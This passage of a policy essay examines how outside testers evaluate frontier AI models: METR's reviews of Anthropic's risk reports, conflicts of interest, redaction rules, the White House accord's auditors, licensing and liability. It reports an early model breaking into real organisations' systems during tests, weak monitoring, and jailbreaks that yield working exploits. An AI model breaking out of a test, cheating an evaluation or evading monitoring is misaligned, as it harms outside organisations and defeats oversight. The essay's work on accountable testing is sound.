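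In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's opinion in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. Their agreement might therefore not extend to the next, more capable model. They also called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

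The reviewers had also seen examples that Anthropic left out of the public version. These examples led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers can't see the examples, so they have to take METR's conclusion on trust.

Jurkovic and colleagues relied solely on Anthropic's internal report and described their review as relatively lightweight. A reviewer in that position can find weak reasoning but not an incident the developer has missed. This had already happened once, in March, when METR (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6's misaligned actions was very low. METR said it would have been less confident if the model hadn't been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Neither METR nor Anthropic knew that an early version of the model had broken into real organisations' systems in January, during one of Irregular's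 tests. The break-ins were far from a catastrophe, so METR's conclusion may still have been right, but its confidence was partly based on an incomplete record.

METR later got much more access, including extensive non-public data, to study how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but thought Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold by July. It is useful for an outsider to raise this, because a developer has an interest in how its own thresholds apply.

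Both reviews cover misaligned models and automated research, not hacking by criminals. Someone who wants to know whether an attacker could use Claude against a hospital therefore needs a capability test and a safeguard test.

METR is better protected from financial pressure than a commercial tester. It is funded mainly by donations, accepts no funding from AI companies and refuses donations from frontier developers' employees, though the companies do give it a large amount of free model access. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not independent enough, has too few staff and has only authority that Anthropic can revoke. Gyges cites METR's own admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works in a shared building that hosts some of those employees.

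The complaint about authority is correct, since METR can't compel Anthropic to do anything. The social ties are also a concern, and the usual rules for financial auditors would probably exclude some METR staff. But METR has publicly criticised Anthropic's evidence, which a captured reviewer would be less likely to do. Staffing is harder to judge from outside. Six people can't read millions of transcripts, so they will have to rely on samples or on AI reviewers, which also make mistakes.

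### Who picks the tester

A developer that picks its own tester can act quickly, choose a firm with the right expertise and limit how many people learn its secrets. It can also choose a firm that it expects to test the model leniently. The developer can't do this if an outside body assigns the tester, as in the Gujarat pollution experiment. But assignment takes longer, and the assigned firm may not know how to draw out the model's full ability.

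Because so few firms are qualified, a mixed arrangement seems more practical. The developer could keep its usual tester, while an outside body assigns a second firm to rerun a random sample of the challenges. The first firm wouldn't know which results would be checked, so it would need to be careful with all of them. It may resist this arrangement, though, because it would have to share private challenges with a competitor.

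### Who pays, and for how long

Having each developer pay its tester directly is simple, but the tester may be reluctant to displease the company paying it. Developers could instead pay into a common fund, perhaps in proportion to what they spend on training, and an independent manager could hire the testers. This works only if the manager, rather than the developer, also chooses the firm. The Frontier Model Forum would be an awkward host for the fund, since its members are the companies whose models need testing.

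A firm paid a fixed fee from a fund would instead profit from running fewer or shorter tests, because it would keep whatever it didn't spend. The contract should therefore set a minimum number of runs and a minimum budget for each, and require that both be published.

Rotation reduces the value of pleasing any one developer. In the fee example, a harsh report cost the firm an expected $600,000 and a soft one $250,000. If a rule limited the firm to one more $500,000 contract, a 20-point higher chance of losing it would cost only:

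0.20 × $500,000 = $100,000

The firm would now do better to report accurately, unless other developers avoid it for its harshness, which they might in an industry with half a dozen large customers.

Rotating testers also makes it harder to compare models. The best comparison of GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra came from one firm running the same tests on both. A new firm would bring different challenges and might take months to build a good harness. One alternative is a long contract that the developer can't cancel over a result it dislikes. The tester would keep its experience and have little to fear until renewal.

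### What testers should disclose

A tester should disclose what share of its revenue comes from the developer, any stake it holds in the developer, any products it builds on the model and any work it does for the developer's rivals. It should also disclose free access and close personal ties. If it discloses only that it received a fee, readers learn little about how much it would lose by upsetting the developer.

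In Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company wrote that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. That is a demanding standard for the firms in this field:

- Amazon would fail because it has invested in Anthropic.
- Palo Alto Networks would probably fail, at least while it sells a consulting service that uses Mythos 5.
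- Irregular might pass or fail, depending on how much of its revenue comes from Anthropic, which neither company has disclosed.

Anthropic also named the consultancy Accenture as an evaluator. Accenture belongs to CrowdStrike's QuiltWorks coalition, which relies partly on Anthropic's models. This doesn't necessarily make Accenture dependent on Anthropic, because it is a large company with many other customers, but this kind of interest should be disclosed in the evaluation itself.

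### Access and the right to publish

More access lets an evaluator check more of what a developer claims. Anthropic found the fourth Claude break-in only because it was assembling transcripts for METR. In October, it expanded METR's access, giving staff access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that they had received company equipment and workspace. In the same article, Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, warned that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Working inside the company could make evaluators more sympathetic to it, and each extra person with access adds to the risk of a leak.

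Under the October arrangement, METR can publish without facing a veto from Anthropic, according to Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. Anthropic can still require METR to remove certain sensitive findings. A developer therefore has at least three options:

| Publication rule | Advantage | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| The developer can block the report | The developer will share secrets more readily | Readers can't know how many bad reports it blocked |
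| The developer can redact, and the evaluator can say so | The conclusion gets out, and readers know that something is missing | Readers may be unable to check the reasoning |
| The evaluator can publish whatever it likes | Readers get the most evidence | The developer may share less, and details of unpatched flaws could help attackers |

METR's work shows why the number of redactions is a poor measure of openness. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the October misalignment review and did neither. In the November study of research speed, it redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed the redactions at the top and listed which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could help other developers move faster.

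The difference probably comes from access. The October reviewers had seen only the Risk Report, while the November team had seen much more secret material. A heavily redacted report from a team with deep access may be more valuable than an unredacted report from a team that saw little. But METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have read it differently, and readers would especially want to see it for themselves.

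For hacking tests, the second rule seems best, with limits on what the developer can remove. Working exploits and unpatched flaws should stay private until there is a fix. The number of runs, the time allowed, the safeguard settings and the tester's overall conclusion rarely need to be kept private, so the contract should guarantee the right to publish them. It should also set a deadline for the developer's review, because a report that appears months after launch can't inform the release decision.

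### Who acts on the result

Even a published warning may have no effect if nobody has to respond to it. Before testing starts, the developer should write down which results would lead it to delay or restrict the release. It could promise, for example, not to make a model generally available while it knows of a jailbreak that gets the model to write working exploits. The tester would then report whether it found such a jailbreak, and the developer's leadership or board would have to explain any decision to release the model anyway.

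Such rules can be too rigid. According to Anthropic, Amazon's bypass of Fable 5 produced an exploit that much weaker models could reproduce. A simple ban on exploits would have treated it the same as a far more dangerous one. The rule should account for severity, and someone other than the developer should help judge it.

If a government makes the decision, the developer also needs some protection. Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* proposes that officials explain in writing the evidence and the standard they applied, specify how the developer can get the restriction lifted, and allow an appeal to another authority. Officials could still withhold narrowly defined national security details. Anthropic got no such explanation in the letter that took Fable off the market.

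### The White House accord's auditors

On September 29, 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI's owner, SpaceX, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of oversight. The companies should have internal controls on their models, an internal team to check those controls, an independent "external auditor or evaluator" to assess whether the controls work, and an independent board committee to receive the reports.

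The accord is voluntary. President Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. In December, the companies agreed on dates, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

- **By December 31, 2026:** form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls.
- **By January 31, 2027:** have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to hold a meeting of the board committee.

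The auditors' work itself has no deadline, and auditors can start a month before the companies must have minimum standards in place. The standards will be the companies' own, so an auditor could truthfully find that a company met them even if they were weak.

Neither Mascellino nor Stan reports any rule on who may serve. The phrase "auditor or evaluator" is broad enough to include an accounting firm, a nonprofit or a security firm, so a security firm apparently qualifies if the developer considers it independent. In the post announcing METR's new access, Anthropic mentioned its pledge under the accord and named SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators.

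A security firm would be a good choice to test some controls but not others. The accord covers models that hack or enter systems in unintended ways, and security firms are well placed to test the barriers against that. It also covers alignment and biological and chemical risks, which need other specialists. Irregular would be an awkward choice to audit the containment of a developer's cyber tests, because it would be judging networks it had supplied.

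The government may offer more guidance later. In October, the White House's AI task force began a 120-day effort to decide how the government should handle AI. *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force commissioned a study of AI risk from the president's science advisers, covering cybersecurity, biosecurity, and model control and accountability. The 120 days end in mid-February, about six weeks after the companies' deadline to hire their auditors.

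### Licences and liability

A licensing system would let an independent body decide who is qualified to audit a frontier developer. The body could require proof of skill, ban certain conflicts of interest and remove firms that perform badly. *Verifying The Stack* (2026), a white paper from the consultancy Alvarez & Marsal, proposes making third-party oversight a permanent part of how the US deploys AI. To its credit, the consultancy declares its interest in the proposal and acknowledges that accreditation, conflicts of interest, the concentration of work in a few firms and liability remain open questions. Whether such a system works depends on how those questions are resolved.

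Licensing testers wouldn't do much on its own. Gujarat's pollution auditors had to be certified, and their reports were still badly wrong. Strict entry rules could also shrink an already small pool of testers and protect the firms that got in first.

Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, raises a more basic objection in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. Cotra thinks the science is not yet advanced enough to justify talk of "verifying" and "auditing". There are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to escape human control, and companies don't make standard claims that an auditor could confirm or refute. A licensed auditor might therefore give official weight to a personal judgement.

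The objection is weaker for hacking, where an exploit either works or doesn't and a second team can often repeat the attack. A first licence could cover only tasks with reasonably clear standards, such as sealing a test network, reporting the test conditions and keeping unpatched flaws secret. It wouldn't certify that the holder can tell whether a model is safe to release.

Grading the audits themselves would also help. A reviewer who reads one internal report and a team that spends months inside the company can both call their work an independent assessment. A standard label would show how much access the assessors had and which conclusions that level of access can support. Developers might then ask for the cheapest level that still sounds respectable, so a regulator or a large customer would have to set the minimum.

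Liability would give testers another reason to be careful. In the fee example, the risk of owing $8 million in damages on top of the lost business would be enough to make honesty more profitable. But broad liability would raise insurance costs, push out small firms and encourage testers to hedge every sentence. Courts would struggle to decide whether a wrong forecast was negligent because the profession has few agreed methods.

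Narrower duties would be easier to enforce. A tester should be liable for misstating its test conditions, hiding a conflict of interest or failing to take basic precautions against harm to outsiders, which would probably include leaving a supposedly offline test connected to the internet. It should not be liable for failing to predict what a model will do with next year's tools. The developer should share responsibility where it supplied the model and could have checked the network, because it could otherwise shift the blame to a small contractor that can't afford to pay damages.

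### A checklist for reading a firm's verdict

1. Did the firm assess the model's hacking ability, its safeguards or the decision to release it?
2. Did it test the model itself? If so, which version, and with which safeguards on?
3. What did the model attack, and was anyone defending it?
4. How many runs did the model get, for how long, and with what tools and budget? If it failed every time, what success rate could the test have missed?
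5. Who chose the firm, who paid it, and does it hope for more work?
6. What else does the firm sell or own, and which answer would earn it money?
7. Could the developer block or edit the report, and what did it remove?
8. Can an outsider check any of the evidence, such as a patch or a published flaw?
9. Did someone read the transcripts, and confirm that the test stayed closed and the model didn't cheat?
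10. Does the conclusion go further than the test, and would a newer model or better tools make it out of date?
11. Has an unconnected evaluator found the same thing with different targets?

Suppose a fictional developer, Tallis, plans to make its model Heron generally available on Monday. Tallis announces that "independent experts have validated the release" and cites three pieces of evidence.

A security firm that Tallis chose and paid tested Heron without safeguards on a simulated company network. Heron failed to take over the network in 20 runs of up to six hours each. A firewall company with early access used Heron to find 60 flaws in its own products, patched 45 of them and called the release "good news for defenders". A government institute has had the model for nine days and hasn't finished testing it.

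| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Contracted test | Heron doesn't reliably take over this network within six hours | Longer attacks, other networks and the safeguards |
| Partner's endorsement | Heron can find real flaws with help from skilled staff | Whether attackers could use it, and how fast other companies would patch |
| Government test | Nothing yet | Everything the institute set out to measure |

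The contracted result is weaker than it looks. After 20 failures, Heron's true success rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, an attacker who could retry in private would have about a 53% chance of succeeding within five attempts. The time limit also weakens the result. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed about 15 hours to take over AISI's hardened network, so a six-hour test would have recorded most of those successes as failures.

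The partner's patches are good evidence that Heron finds flaws in commercial software, but not that it is safe to release. Its ability to find flaws is a reason to give it to defenders and also a reason to worry about criminals having it. The company's praise for the release adds little, because the company plans to sell a service that uses the model. The government test is unfinished, so it is no reason for either comfort or alarm.

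Nobody has tested the safeguards that ordinary customers would meet, so if Tallis makes Heron generally available on Monday, it will be relying on its own judgment and can't claim that outside experts validated the release. The evidence supports giving Heron to vetted defenders under close monitoring, since the partner has shown a benefit and restricted access limits who could misuse it. Before a wider release, Tallis should have jailbreak specialists attack the finished product, wait for the institute's results, and extend the network test to at least 59 runs, each lasting a day or more. If Heron failed all 59, that would be enough to rule out a success rate above 5%.
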